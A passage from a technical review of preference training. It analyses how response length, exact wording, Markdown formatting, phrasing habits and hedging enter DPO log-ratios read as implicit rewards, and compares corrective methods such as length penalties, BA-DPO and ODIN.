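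The printed equation has no constant term, though papers often leave one out even when the software fits one. If the fit had none, and R² was measured relative to zero instead of the mean, the values could be badly inflated. For example, a policy that gave every summary a log-ratio of 10 nats, whatever its length, would have an R² of about 88% at the lengths of the preferred TL;DR summaries. With a constant term, its R² would be zero. The paper gives the results only as a plot, so it is hard to tell from the numbers whether the fit included a constant.

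Drift can't easily explain why R² was higher at small budgets. In the two-wordings example, R² rises with the size of the shift, so if drift were the cause, policies that have moved further should have a higher R². Rafailov and colleagues found the opposite within each model size. Their result is therefore better evidence than the level of R² in Park and colleagues' study that the policies learned something about length.

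Across model sizes, however, drift may contribute to the differences in R². At the same β, the 1B model moved much further from its reference policy than the larger models did, which would tend to raise its R². The 1B model did have the highest R² of any size, whereas among policies of the same size, those that moved least had the highest R².

### What limited capacity could mean

At the KL-regularised optimum, β changes only the scale of the log-ratio, so a tight KL budget does not by itself make a policy concentrate on simple features. The budget can change the features' shares of the log-ratio only if something else keeps the policy from reaching that optimum.

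Training time is one possible explanation. An early checkpoint has a small KL divergence and, if the policy learns length quickly, a high length R². In that case, the KL budget would only indicate how long training had lasted, and training longer at the same β should lower the R².

Model size could work differently. A small model may have a poor internal estimate of which summary is better. If so, length would keep some weight no matter how long training lasted, as in the earlier example of an imperfect quality estimate.

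Rafailov and colleagues connect their hypothesis to Im and Li's finding that DPO learns some preferences sooner than others. That finding makes the hypothesis plausible but doesn't test it, since length never varied in Im and Li's experiments.

### Longer outputs, smaller share

Park and colleagues found that a lower β, which allows a larger KL budget, gives longer outputs. Rafailov and colleagues found that length explains less of the log-ratio when the budget is larger. These results are compatible because R² depends on how the weight that the policy puts on length compares with everything else that has changed. R² can therefore fall even as that weight grows and outputs get longer.

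Suppose a policy with a small budget has a log-ratio variance of 8, of which length contributes 4, so length R² is 50%. With a larger budget, the weight on length doubles, which doubles the increase in average length and raises length's contribution to the variance to 16. If everything else now contributes 48, length R² falls to 25%. The policy writes longer answers than before, even though length explains a smaller share of the variance in its log-ratio, read as a reward.

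Park and colleagues' results support this. KL divergence and length were only weakly correlated across runs with different β values and length penalties. Some length-penalised policies with a low β moved further from the reference policy and won more comparisons than unpenalised policies at β = 0.5, yet their answers were not longer. Much of the KL divergence must therefore have come from changes other than length.

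In the solved example, length's share falls during a single run as the slower features catch up. But when runs with different β are compared after equal training, the share rises with the KL budget. The table shows this second comparison, with every run stopped at t = 4 and learning speeds of 4 for length and 0.25 for accuracy.

| β | KL divergence (nats) | Increase in average length (standard deviations) | Length's share of variance |
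|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.70 | 1.0 | 71% |
| 0.1 | 32 | 8.0 | 99% |

Rafailov and colleagues' pattern matches the early-learning explanation if it comes mainly from differences between earlier and later checkpoints. If it comes mainly from differences between values of β, unequal learning speeds alone predict the opposite. Their experiment has 105 DPO policies (three model sizes, seven values of β and five checkpoints), so one could distinguish these cases by tracking R² along each run and then comparing it across runs at the same checkpoint.

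A wide budget may also allow changes unrelated to quality. DPO on a fixed dataset can lower its loss by fitting details of individual pairs, and a low β lets it fit them more closely. Fitting these details would add variance to the log-ratio and so reduce length R². The falling win rates in Rafailov and colleagues' wide-budget runs are consistent with this, so the lower length R² at high KL is poor evidence that the log-ratio has moved closer to what people value.

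Their own theory of why DPO goes wrong on unfamiliar responses treats writing as a series of decisions, in which the value of an unfinished response depends on the values of all possible next tokens, including ones absent from the training data. When β is low, the calculation approaches the maximum of those values, so an overestimate for one unfamiliar token has more influence. The theory therefore predicts more extrapolation with larger budgets, whereas the capacity hypothesis predicts more with smaller ones. Both can hold only if the theory describes how far a policy goes beyond its data and the hypothesis describes how much of that movement length explains.

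Lamparth and colleagues cite a related result on TL;DR from another 2024 study of DPO. The study used beam search, which looks for responses with high probability under the policy by keeping several partial responses at each step and extending the best of them. When the search kept more than five candidates, responses became extremely long, although the policy itself had not changed. The same happened with a PPO policy. The results concern how long responses get, so they don't establish length's share of the log-ratio.

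### Newer models and other training recipes

Pythia dates from 2023, and all the models in the two regressions are small by current standards. Rafailov and colleagues also found overoptimisation in Gemma 2 2B on HH, but they report no length regression for it. A brief search found no replication of either regression on models from 2025 or 2026. Three sizes from one family are too few to tell whether length would explain even less of the log-ratio in larger models, especially since the clearest difference is between the smallest model and the other two.

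Some newer recipes also normalise the DPO loss by length, which changes what the regression would measure. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, describes length-normalised DPO with β = 5. This multiplies the summed log-ratio by 5/50 = 0.1 for a 50-token response, the same factor as in Park and colleagues' main runs, and by 0.01 for a 500-token response. Because this loss compares average log-ratios, a replication on such a model would have to regress both the average and the total log-ratio on length. It would also need several answers to each prompt and separate results for samples from the trained and reference policies.

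## Formatting, hedging and exact wording in the log-ratio

A log-ratio is computed for one exact string of tokens, so it can differ between responses that mean the same thing. Fine-tuning can make "Yes, certainly" more likely and "Yes, of course" less likely, even though most rewards would score them alike. At the KL-regularised optimum, two responses to the same prompt with equal rewards have equal log-ratios, whatever their wording. In a real policy, the log-ratio also depends on which wordings the training data contained.

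### How one training step spreads to other wordings

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to get a reward from the same language model. An explicit reward model, the kind that RLHF uses, multiplies the hidden state h(x,y) at the end of a response by a learned vector u. An implicit reward model takes β times the log-ratio as the reward. Both can train on the same pairs with the same loss.

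They worked out how one training step on a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l changes the reward of some other response ȳ to a prompt x̄. To keep the algebra manageable, they held the hidden states fixed and trained only the last layer. For the explicit model,

change in reward = ηg · h(x̄,ȳ)·[h(x,y_w) − h(x,y_l)],

where η is the learning rate and g is a weight between 0 and 1 that is larger when the model ranks the pair wrongly. The words matter only through the hidden states. If two paraphrases have similar hidden states, their rewards rise and fall together.

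For the implicit model, to first order in η,

change in reward ≈ β²ηg · [S(ȳ,y_w) − S(ȳ,y_l)].

S compares every token of ȳ with every token of the training response. Each comparison contributes the similarity of the two preceding contexts, measured by their hidden states, multiplied by a token-match coefficient ρ. Let p be the policy's next-token distribution just before a token a of ȳ, and q its distribution just before a token b of the training response. Then

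ρ = 1[a = b] − q(a) − p(b) + Σ_w p(w)q(w),

where 1[a = b] is 1 if the tokens are identical and 0 otherwise.

Suppose both contexts are the same, and the policy gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, "sure" 0.3, and many other tokens a tiny share each. The last term is then about 0.34. If the chosen response has "yes" here, ρ is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.34 = 0.34 for another response with "yes", but −0.3 − 0.5 + 0.34 = −0.46 for one with "sure". Training on "yes" therefore lowers the probability of its synonym "sure". Probabilities at one position must sum to one, so tokens that are plausible there, often including synonyms, compete with each other.

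### Unseen tokens

Theorem 2 of the same paper shows this dependence in a simple case. It assumes that every training response is one token long, that the hidden states stay fixed, and that both kinds of model can rank all the training pairs correctly. With a small enough learning rate, the training loss then goes to zero for both. But on pairs of tokens that never appeared in training, the implicit model's accuracy is exactly 50% at every step.

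The unembedding matrix has one row per token, and a response's score is the product of its row with the prompt's hidden state. The normalising constant cancels in the difference between two log-probabilities, so a training step changes only the rows of the chosen and rejected tokens. The log-ratios of unseen tokens therefore stay equal to each other, and a tie counts as half correct.

The explicit model applies the same vector u to every response, so what it learns from one token applies to all tokens. The theorem shows that u eventually points in the direction that separates chosen from rejected hidden states by the widest margin. The model can then rank unseen tokens correctly if the language model already gives similar hidden states to responses of similar quality.

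Both restrictions limit where the theorem applies, because longer responses share most of their common words with the training data and ordinary fine-tuning also changes the hidden states. The theorem identifies a mechanism, but experiments are needed to measure how strong it is in practice.

### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

Razin and colleagues trained all the parameters in their experiments. They began with 80 prompts from the persona dataset that Im and Li also used, each asking whether the model agrees with a statement. They wrote four chosen responses that agree, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four rejected ones that disagree, such as "My judgement: no". Across four models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, both kinds of reward model ranked these responses perfectly, even for new prompts.

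They then tested paraphrases, such as "My response would be certainly" against "I lean toward nope". The explicit models scored 100%. The implicit models scored about 2%, where guessing would give 50%, so they almost always ranked the paraphrases in the wrong order. Negative values of ρ could produce this reversal. The wording may also have exaggerated it, because the agreeing paraphrases begin with "My", as do half of the rejected training responses. The update equation implies that a paraphrase's reward falls when it shares an opening token with a rejected response.

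A more realistic test used 2,000 training pairs from UltraFeedback and six instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-4.1 paraphrased the responses in 200 test pairs, with as little overlap with the original wording as possible, and also translated them into French and Spanish. Razin and colleagues checked 40 of the paraphrases by hand and found that 39 kept the original meaning. The table gives the average accuracy over the six models, including on three test sets about other subjects.

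| Test set | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, original wording | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| UltraFeedback, French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| RewardBench, maths | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| RewardBench, code | 75.4% | 83.0% |

The explicit models were more accurate on all four versions of UltraFeedback, but the drops in accuracy fit the theory less well than the accuracies themselves. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by 6.5 percentage points for the explicit models and 6.7 for the implicit ones. Because the implicit models started closer to chance, they lost 46% of their margin over guessing, against 26% for the explicit models. Translation replaces more of the words than paraphrasing does, yet the implicit models lost only about 3 points and the explicit ones 9 to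 11. Dependence on exact tokens alone would not produce that pattern. The implicit models may have relied partly on length and layout, which translation tends to preserve.

Much of the argument therefore depends on the 10-point gap before any rewording. Razin and colleagues also attribute this gap to wording, since the test responses are similar in kind to the training responses but use different words. That is plausible, though other differences in how the two models learn from 2,000 pairs could contribute.

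On maths and code, the implicit models did as well or better, so sensitivity to wording does not make the implicit reward worse everywhere. Razin and colleagues leave the reason to future work. When they trained on RewardMATH instead, both kinds of model scored 97% on held-out pairs from the same set. On RewardBench's maths problems, the explicit models scored 98.8% and the implicit ones 51.5%, while on code the implicit models again led, with 74.0% to 60.4%. The maths gap is the widest outside the persona test, but the two maths sets differ in their problems as well as their wording.

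Razin and colleagues also tested other explanations for the gap. Dropping the reference policy from the implicit reward didn't close it, nor did giving the explicit model the average hidden state over all tokens. They then tested whether an implicit model must learn to generate correct answers before it can identify them, using a puzzle that asks for a route through a network visiting every point once. The implicit models identified the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs but never generated one.

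### A cause separate from early stopping

Stopping early can't explain these results. Both kinds of model ranked over 99% of their training pairs correctly, and in the UltraFeedback runs the average loss was below 0.04. A loss that low requires an average implicit-reward gap of more than 3.2 between chosen and rejected responses, which at the main setting of β = 0.01 is a log-ratio gap of more than 320 nats. The policies had moved far from the reference policy but still ranked paraphrases poorly. Results were similar in UltraFeedback runs on the 8-billion-parameter model with other values of β.

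This distortion can therefore arise even when the network learns all features at the same speed. DPO's loss constrains the log-ratios only of responses in the dataset, and the log-ratios of all other responses depend on how the network generalises. Training for more steps on the same pairs doesn't fix this.

RLHF may be less affected because its policy samples many wordings during training and an explicit reward model scores each one. But a wording that the policy rarely samples would still get most of its log-ratio from updates on other responses.

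Anyone who reads a log-ratio as a reward can estimate this noise by scoring several paraphrases of each response. Paraphrases with the same meaning, length and layout should have nearly the same reward, so the variance in their log-ratios is mostly due to wording. If that variance is as large as the variance between different answers to the same prompt, a single log-ratio is weak evidence about the answer's content.

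### Formatting and the identity of the writer

Lists and bold type are also made of particular tokens, but they recur across thousands of responses, so a policy can learn them as general patterns. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) found in *From Lists to Emojis* that human raters, GPT-4 and many leading reward models favour lists, bold text, links and emojis. A policy trained on such preferences could format heavily and still reflect its reward accurately.

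Preference labels alone can't show whether formatting deserves that reward. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) models each annotator's choice as depending on the quality of a response plus a personal bias towards some attribute, such as Markdown. The paper proves that the votes reveal how annotators' biases differ but not the average bias. Annotators would cast the same votes if Markdown were useful and nobody were biased, or if Markdown were worthless and everyone were equally biased towards it. A researcher therefore needs other evidence of what the reward should be before calling the weight on Markdown an error.

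They also introduced a bias of known size. They ended each UltraFeedback response with a signature whose first name suggested a gender and a race, and simulated 60 annotators whose average bias towards each favoured attribute was about 1 in log-odds. The policy used the signatures about equally often before DPO, but gave the favoured marker a probability of 0.96 afterwards.

In this case we can estimate a change in the log-ratio from the outputs. The rate went from even odds to 0.96, so responses with the favoured marker gained about log(0.96/0.04) = 3.2 nats relative to otherwise similar responses without it. At the optimum, as in the earlier two-response example, a reward of 1 gives a gap of 10 nats at β = 0.1 and 2 nats at β = 0.5. The same rate could therefore mean too little weight or too much, depending on β. Even if we knew which, we would need the matching figure for quality to tell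 whether the signature was overweighted.

Ferrara and colleagues report that DPO also learned real annotators' shared preferences for longer answers and for Markdown in MultiPref, a dataset with judgments from 227 people.

Formatting can predict the label even when no rater favours it. Some developers build preference data without a judge, taking every chosen response from a larger model and every rejected one from a smaller model of the same family. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show that any difference in the two models' habits then predicts the label. If a fraction p_c of the larger model's responses has some feature and a fraction p_r of the smaller model's does, a rule that looks only at that feature picks the chosen response with accuracy

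½ + ½|p_c − p_r|.

If the larger model uses bold type in 90% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, the rule is right 80% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't change this. Averaging across subjects can also obscure differences between the models. One model might use more headings in maths and fewer in code, so that headings are highly predictive within each subject but not overall.

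Curci and colleagues tested how well style alone separates chosen from rejected responses. They described answers to grade-school maths problems by eleven features, such as bold type and hash marks, excluding length. A simple linear classifier reached an AUROC of 83% on data from one pair of models and 100% on data from another. AUROC is the probability that the classifier scores a random chosen response higher than a random rejected one. In one of the two datasets, chosen and rejected responses had almost no difference in length.

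They then used length-normalised DPO to train models on data from single pairs and on a dataset in which a judge had ranked responses from many models. The accuracy of the implicit reward on the training pairs was about 27% higher with single-pair data, but benchmark results were better with the judged dataset. For the 1-billion-parameter OLMo2-1B-SFT, the judged dataset raised the average score by 4.8 percentage points, while the single-pair datasets lowered it by 0.1 on average.

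The implicit reward in these runs is β times the average log-ratio per token, so these results are evidence about log-ratios as well as outputs. The log-ratios separated the training pairs unusually well while the model gained little. The results do not establish that formatting caused this separation, because a 32-billion-parameter model and a 0.6-billion-parameter one also differ in accuracy and vocabulary, and Curci and colleagues did not vary the formatting to test its effect.

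They tested this indirectly by drawing responses from nine models, still without a judge, so that no single model's habits would identify the chosen responses. The average benchmark gain rose for three of the four models they trained, in one case from 0.8 points to 2.0, but stayed well below the gain from judged data. This supports the idea that the trained models were learning to recognise the writer, and formatting is only one cue for doing so.

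The grade-school maths problems would allow a sharper test because each has a known answer. One could regress a policy's log-ratio on the eleven style features and on whether the answer is right. If style still had a large weight among equally correct answers, the policy would have learned, in part, to favour certain formatting.

### Phrasing habits such as "not X but Y"

A habit of phrasing falls between formatting and exact wording because it recurs across subjects, as lists do, but can be worded in several ways. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude et al., 2026) studies constructions that define a claim by what it excludes. In computational-linguistics papers, "rather than" appeared 0.13 times per thousand words in 2019 and 0.99 times in 2026. Recent GPT models used it even more often when they wrote papers from the same titles and abstracts.

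To see whether preference training could be the cause, the researchers compared chosen and rejected responses in four datasets, adjusting for length. The table gives the factor by which each phrase multiplies the odds that a response was chosen.

| Dataset | Judge | "Rather than" | "Not X but Y" | "Not only X but Y" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 1.39 |
| Tülu 3 | GPT-4o | 1.09 | 0.81 | 1.14 |
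| HelpSteer2 | People | 1.37 | 1.06 | 1.41 |
| HelpSteer3 | People | 1.24 | 1.25 | 1.13 |

Small preferences like these could have a large effect on the optimal policy. A factor of 1.24 corresponds to a reward difference of log 1.24 ≈ 0.22. Dividing by β = 0.1 gives 2.2 nats, so the optimal policy would multiply the odds of using the phrase by about 8.6. This assumes that the phrase itself caused the preference, which these data can't establish, since responses with the phrase may be better in other ways.

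Pairs of nearly identical sentences give better evidence about reward models. Zamaraeva and colleagues took 424 sentences from real papers and replaced each "rather than" clause with a clause of similar length that made no contrast. Four open reward models all scored the originals higher on average, by 0.26 to 1.13 points, and each scored the original higher in about 70% of pairs. Differences in sentiment did not explain this. But the replacements also changed the meaning, so the scores may reflect the content of the clauses instead of the "rather than" construction.

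Tülu 3 8B, a tuned model with a public training history, shows no sign that DPO added the expected frequent use of "rather than". It is available in versions saved after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO, and after a final stage of reinforcement learning. In papers written from 2026 abstracts, the three versions used the phrase 0.44, 0.22 and 0.21 times per thousand words. Each rate is based on at most about two dozen uses, so the apparent fall may be chance. Commercial models use the phrase heavily, but their preference data are not public.

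These versions are public, so anyone could compute the log-ratio between the first two on the original and altered sentences. That would show whether DPO raised the probability of the contrast in places where the model might have used it, even if the phrase remained rare in its output.

### Hedging and expressed confidence

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found in *Relying on the Unreliable* that human choices in preference datasets were biased against text that expresses uncertainty. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that reward models used for PPO give higher scores to responses that state high confidence, regardless of quality. A policy trained on such rewards should hedge less.

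Training may make other forms of caution more common. The judges of UltraFeedback and Tülu 3 score honesty as one of four aspects, and UltraFeedback's definition of honesty includes expressing uncertainty. UltraFeedback randomly assigned instructions to the models that wrote its responses, which let Zamaraeva and colleagues compare the instructions' effects. Compared with an instruction to be helpful, an instruction to be honest raised the odds of "not X but Y" by 34% and of "rather than" by 15%, and lowered the odds of "not only X but Y" by 32%. An instruction to state a level of confidence did not make any of these phrases more common. The experiment tested prompts on models from 2023, so it doesn't establish whether training for honesty has the same effect.

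Recent models also use "rather than" to hedge, as in "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism". Two language models coded samples of the phrase, and the share that both labeled as hedges was zero in 2019 papers and 28% for GPT-5.6-sol. In papers by Claude models, the share was 11% in first drafts and 23% after the model revised the paper in response to a critical review.

A single hedging feature would therefore combine phrases that raters may treat differently. "I'm not sure" expresses doubt about the answer, while "this suggests a link but doesn't prove one" limits a claim that the writer otherwise supports. If preference training makes the first kind less common and the second more common, a regression that counts both as hedges could give hedging almost no weight, even though the policy had changed how often it used each. The higher share in revised papers also suggests that any measurement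 should cover several kinds of prompt.

### What counting changed tokens leaves out

The idea that fine-tuning mostly changes style comes in large part from *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023). They let a tuned model write an answer, then checked how highly the untuned base model ranked each token given the same preceding text. At most positions, both models ranked the same token first. The tokens whose rank had shifted were mostly stylistic, such as discourse markers and safety disclaimers.

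A count of shifted tokens doesn't measure their share of the log-ratio, because the log-ratio depends on probability, not rank. If tuning raises a token's probability from 0.51 to 0.99, the log-ratio gains 0.66 nats but the token's rank stays the same. Raising a token's probability from 0.34 to 0.36 can move it into first place but adds only 0.06 nats. A few factual tokens could therefore contribute more to the log-ratio than many stylistic ones, or less.

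Even the number of nats a feature adds to the log-ratio can mislead. Suppose tuning makes every answer to a prompt open with the same friendly phrase, which adds 5 nats to each log-ratio. Those 5 nats are a large part of every total, but they cancel when two answers are compared, so, like the constant for the prompt, they carry no information about which answer is better.

A stylistic token's log-ratio can also reflect reward for content. Suppose only correctness earns reward, with r/β equal to 3 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The reference policy gets the answer right 80% of the time after the opening word "First", but only 40% of the time after "Obviously". By the token formula for the optimum, "First" then has a log-ratio about 0.63 nats higher than "Obviously", since log(0.8e³ + 0.2) ≈ 2.79 and log(0.4e³ + 0.6) ≈ 2.16. The optimal policy raises the probability of "First" relative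 to "Obviously" because correct answers follow it more often. Someone who sorted the tokens into style and content would wrongly conclude that the word itself earned reward.

Comparisons with a base model also pick up changes from supervised fine-tuning, which the formula connecting log-ratios to rewards doesn't cover. A study of preference training should compare the tuned model with its reference policy instead.

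Among newer work, the breakdown of the implicit reward by position in *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* captures the size of each change, but positions don't separate style from content. A closer approach would sort tokens into categories and, for each response, sum the log-ratio terms in category c to get L_c. With L for the total log-ratio, and comparing only responses to the same prompt,

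share of category c = Cov(L_c, L) / Var(L).

These shares add up to 1, and a phrase that adds the same amount to every answer's log-ratio contributes nothing. A category that tends to offset the rest can have a negative share. The problem with "First" and "Obviously" remains, so the shares show where the log-ratio changes, which may differ from what increases the reward.

### Measurements by feature

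None of these studies calculates such a share for formatting or hedging. The table separates their measurements of the data and reward models from those of tuned policies.

| Feature | Preference data or reward models | Outputs of tuned policies | Log-ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | Explicit reward models rank paraphrases better | Not tested | Ranking accuracy on paraphrases and translations |
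| Lists, bold type and other Markdown | Raters and reward models favour them; style can separate chosen from rejected | DPO absorbs a preference for Markdown | Accuracy on training pairs that differ in style, with no share for style |
| Planted signature | Bias of about 1 in log-odds | Probability of 0.96 after DPO | About 3.2 nats, inferred from the outputs |
| "Rather than", "not X but Y" | Small preferences that vary by dataset; reward models favour "rather than" clauses | Common in commercial models, rare in Tülu 3 8B | None |
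| Hedging and confidence | Bias against stated uncertainty and towards stated confidence | Hedging with "rather than" is common in some recent models | None |

For exact wording, the log-ratio evidence is direct but reported as accuracy, which shows only whether a ranking is right. It doesn't measure how many nats the log-ratio shifts when the wording changes compared with when the content changes. For formatting, the nearest evidence comes from data in which style, quality and the writer's identity all vary together. To separate these without new training, a researcher could edit existing responses into matched pairs that differ only in layout or hedging, then score them with a public policy and its reference policy.

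## Training changes meant to separate style from reward

Scoring matched pairs measures how much a finished policy's log-ratio reflects style. Developers have tried to keep style out of the log-ratio during training by changing the loss, the reward model or the data. They usually judge these changes by answer length and win rate, but a policy can write shorter answers while its log-ratio still reflects the reward poorly. Because few policies train all the way to the optimum, it also matters whether a method changes what the policy learns early.

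### A length penalty in the DPO loss

Park and colleagues start from the RLHF objective and subtract a penalty α for every token:

average of (r(x,y) − α|y|) − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

This is the usual objective with r − α|y| in place of r, so the optimum has the usual form:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp((r(x,y) − α|y|)/β) / Z(x)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x,y) = β log [π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + α|y| + β log Z(x).

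When we put this reward into the Bradley-Terry model, Z(x) cancels as before. Write u for the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The loss is then

−log σ( u + α(|y_w| − |y_l|) ).

The extra term changes each pair's weight in the update to σ(−u − α(|y_w| − |y_l|)), where u is zero at the start of training. With α = 0.01, a pair starts with a weight of σ(1) = 0.73 if the chosen response is 100 tokens shorter than the rejected one and 0.27 if it is 100 tokens longer, whereas plain DPO starts both pairs at 0.5.

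To interpret the log-ratio of a policy trained with a length penalty α|y| as a reward, one has to add the penalty back. If two equally good answers have 100 and 400 tokens, with α = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the shorter answer's log-ratio is 0.01 × 300/0.1 = 30 nats higher at the optimum. Adding α|y| to the implicit reward removes this difference and recovers the reward behind people's choices, including any preference for length. If people overvalue length by exactly α per token, the uncorrected implicit reward is closer to what the developer intended, but one can't tell from the comparisons whether they do.

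Adding back the full penalty overcorrects until training reaches the optimum. At the start of training, every log-ratio is zero, so the corrected reward is α|y|, which ranks answers only by length. Suppose people don't care about length and the policy has moved halfway to its final weight on length. The log-ratio then contains only half the penalty, so adding back the full penalty leaves a false reward of α/2 per token.

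The linear approximation for DPO shows what the penalty does to learning order. It becomes

dθ/dt ≈ (β/4) Σ_Δ (w − αe − βθ),

where e is 1 for length and 0 for every other feature. The penalty lowers the weight that length is heading for but leaves the learning speeds alone. Length is still a quick feature, and if α is larger than the reward's own weight on length, the policy quickly learns to be brief.

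Park and colleagues' penalties were probably that large. For the length comparisons they used α = 0.01 on HH and 0.05 on TL;DR. The earlier estimates of how length correlates with the hidden reward imply that the reward rises by only 0.001 to 0.002 per token on HH and 0.02 to 0.04 on TL;DR. At the optimum, the penalised policies should therefore write shorter answers than the reference policy. Their answers were still slightly longer, which suggests that the policies were not at the optimum. The penalty controlled the length of the answers better than it removed the effect of length from the log-ratio. Length still explained a substantial share of the log-ratio on the policies' own samples, though drift may account for some of that.

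The penalty improved quality overall, as judged by GPT-4. At the same β, it raised win rates slightly on HH and lowered them slightly on TL;DR, but neither change was statistically significant. At the same answer length, penalised policies with a low β beat unpenalised ones with β = 0.5 by close to 20% on HH and 15% on TL;DR. After two passes through HH, the penalised policy had a higher win rate than plain DPO, though its answers were about half as long and its KL divergence was less than 40% as large.

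Rafailov and colleagues found in their study of overoptimisation that the penalised loss did worse than plain DPO at small KL budgets. This may be because the policy has learned mostly to write longer responses early in training. If the judge's ratings favour longer responses, the penalty would then remove the main source of wins before other improvements have replaced it.

### Learning the size of the bias

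A developer who uses the length penalty has to guess α. In bias-adjusted DPO (BA-DPO), which Ferrara and colleagues published in September 2026, training estimates the corresponding number. The developer names an attribute, such as being much longer than the other response, and the loss becomes

−log σ( u + b·Δδ ).

Here Δδ is 1 if only the chosen response has the attribute, −1 if only the rejected one has it, and 0 otherwise. The bias parameter b can be a single number for all annotators, or a shared average plus a deviation for each one. At b = 1 and u = 0, pairs start with weights of 0.27 and 0.73, as in the 100-token example.

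Votes can't separate a bias that annotators share from real reward, so the split of the shared preference between the policy and the separate parameter b depends on which learns faster. On pairs that differ only in the attribute, the policy's implicit reward and b receive the same gradient. If their learning speeds are k and κ respectively, the policy ends up with a fraction k/(k + κ) of the preference. BA-DPO therefore changes what the policy learns first, because b can learn the shared preference sooner.

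Ferrara and colleagues prove that if each of m annotators has an independent bias parameter, the average of those parameters moves m times more slowly under gradient descent than a shared average would. More of the bias can then end up in the policy.

BA-DPO was tested on Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.1-8B. In the experiment with planted signatures, it removed 81–95% of the shift that DPO had caused, and its KL divergence was about two thirds of DPO's. For one of the two planted biases, the votes favoured the marked response by 0.70 in log-odds on pairs that differed only in the name. The learned parameter settled at 0.62 to 0.68, so it captured most of the bias in the votes.

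On MultiPref, where the annotators are real, the researchers also checked the implicit reward directly. They measured its accuracy in predicting people's choices on held-out pairs that differed in the attribute, then subtracted its accuracy on pairs that did not. The difference should be positive for a policy that has learned to favour length. The table gives averages over three training runs, with length as the attribute.

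| Method | Tokens, 0.5B | Accuracy gap, 0.5B (points) | Tokens, 8B | Accuracy gap, 8B (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 289 | – | 310 | – |
| DPO | 385 | 12.6 | 378 | 9.5 |
| BA-DPO, one parameter | 341 | 1.9 | 344 | 3.4 |
| BA-DPO, shared average and deviations | 335 | 0.1 | 347 | 4.6 |
| Length penalty, α = 0.005 | 311 | −4.0 | 317 | −3.8 |
| SamPO (down-sampled KL) | 421 | 8.8 | 383 | 6.1 |

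BA-DPO removed most of the accuracy gap but only about half of the added length. SamPO had a smaller gap than DPO but produced longer answers, so the implicit reward can rely less on length even as answers get longer.

The negative gap under the length penalty may not be the inverted bias that Ferrara and colleagues take it for, because an unbiased reward can also produce a negative gap. Suppose people's bias towards length adds 1 to the log-odds of choosing the longer response, the quality difference in every pair adds 1 to the log-odds of choosing the better one, and quality is unrelated to length. A reward that perfectly tracks quality would predict 73% of choices between equally long responses. Where lengths differ, it would predict 88% of choices if the better response is longer and 50% if it is shorter, or 69% on average. Its gap would be −4 points, about what the length penalty produced.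 If longer responses are usually better, the gap for an unbiased reward would be higher. A gap of zero is therefore not a reliable target, although DPO's gap of 12.6 points is hard to explain without some reliance on length or on something that accompanies it.

Checking only a model's answers can miss a formatting bias in its implicit reward. With Markdown as the attribute, DPO on the 0.5B model raised the rate of formatted answers from 58% to 62%, which is within measurement uncertainty. Yet its implicit reward had an accuracy gap of 6.6 points. BA-DPO reduced the gap to 0.4 points or less on the 0.5B model, and from 6.7 to 3.3 points on the 8B model.

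These are differences in accuracy, so they don't show how many nats the attribute contributes to the log-ratio. BA-DPO controls only the attributes the developer names. By default, it keeps each one about as common as in the reference policy, which may not be the right rate.

### Separate rewards for length and quality

RLHF allows developers to correct the reward before the policy sees it. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave a reward model two outputs, or heads, which compute a quality reward r_Q and a length reward r_L from the same hidden state. During reward-model training, the sum r_Q + r_L has to predict people's choices. An added loss,

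|ρ(r_Q, length)| − ρ(r_L, length),

pushes the quality reward's correlation with length towards zero and the length reward's correlation towards 1. Here ρ is the Pearson correlation across a training batch. Another term pushes the heads' weight vectors towards being perpendicular. Afterwards the developer discards the length head and trains the policy on r_Q alone.

Chen and colleagues trained the reward model from Vicuna-7B on about 22,000 human comparisons. Kendall's rank correlation between its reward and length was 0.01, compared with 0.42 for an ordinary reward model. Its accuracy on test pairs was only slightly lower, at 69.2% compared with 70.1%.

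ODIN looks less successful when its accuracy is split by whether people chose the longer or the shorter response. People chose the longer response in 66% of test pairs, and ODIN ranked 82.4% of those pairs correctly. It ranked only 45.4% correctly when people chose the shorter response. These figures imply that the quality head scored the longer response higher in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary reward model. The quality head's reward was almost uncorrelated with length across the test set, but it still favoured the longer response more often than people did.

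One possible reason is that the correlation pools answers to different prompts, so a positive trend within prompts can cancel out a negative trend between them. Policy training responds to the trend within a prompt, so it may still reward longer answers even though ODIN's correlation is near zero.

Completely removing the correlation between reward and length could also introduce a bias against length. In the earlier solved example with β = 1, where length earns no reward but has a correlation of 0.5 with accuracy, a developer would have to change the reward from accuracy to accuracy − 0.5 × length. The weight on length then stays at zero after the first training step, which solves the problem of early learning. But it ends at −0.5, so the longer of two equally accurate answers has the lower log-ratio. Length R² is zero at that optimum despite this negative weight.

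At lengths of 210 tokens or more, policies trained on the quality head had higher GPT-4 scores than the best ordinary policies of similar length, even though the ordinary policies had length penalties, reward clipping and a larger search over settings. This held for both PPO and a simpler reinforcement-learning algorithm. Eight students who compared answers from policies matched for length also preferred ODIN's. These results suggest that the quality head helped with more than brevity, but Chen and colleagues did not compare log-ratios with either reward.

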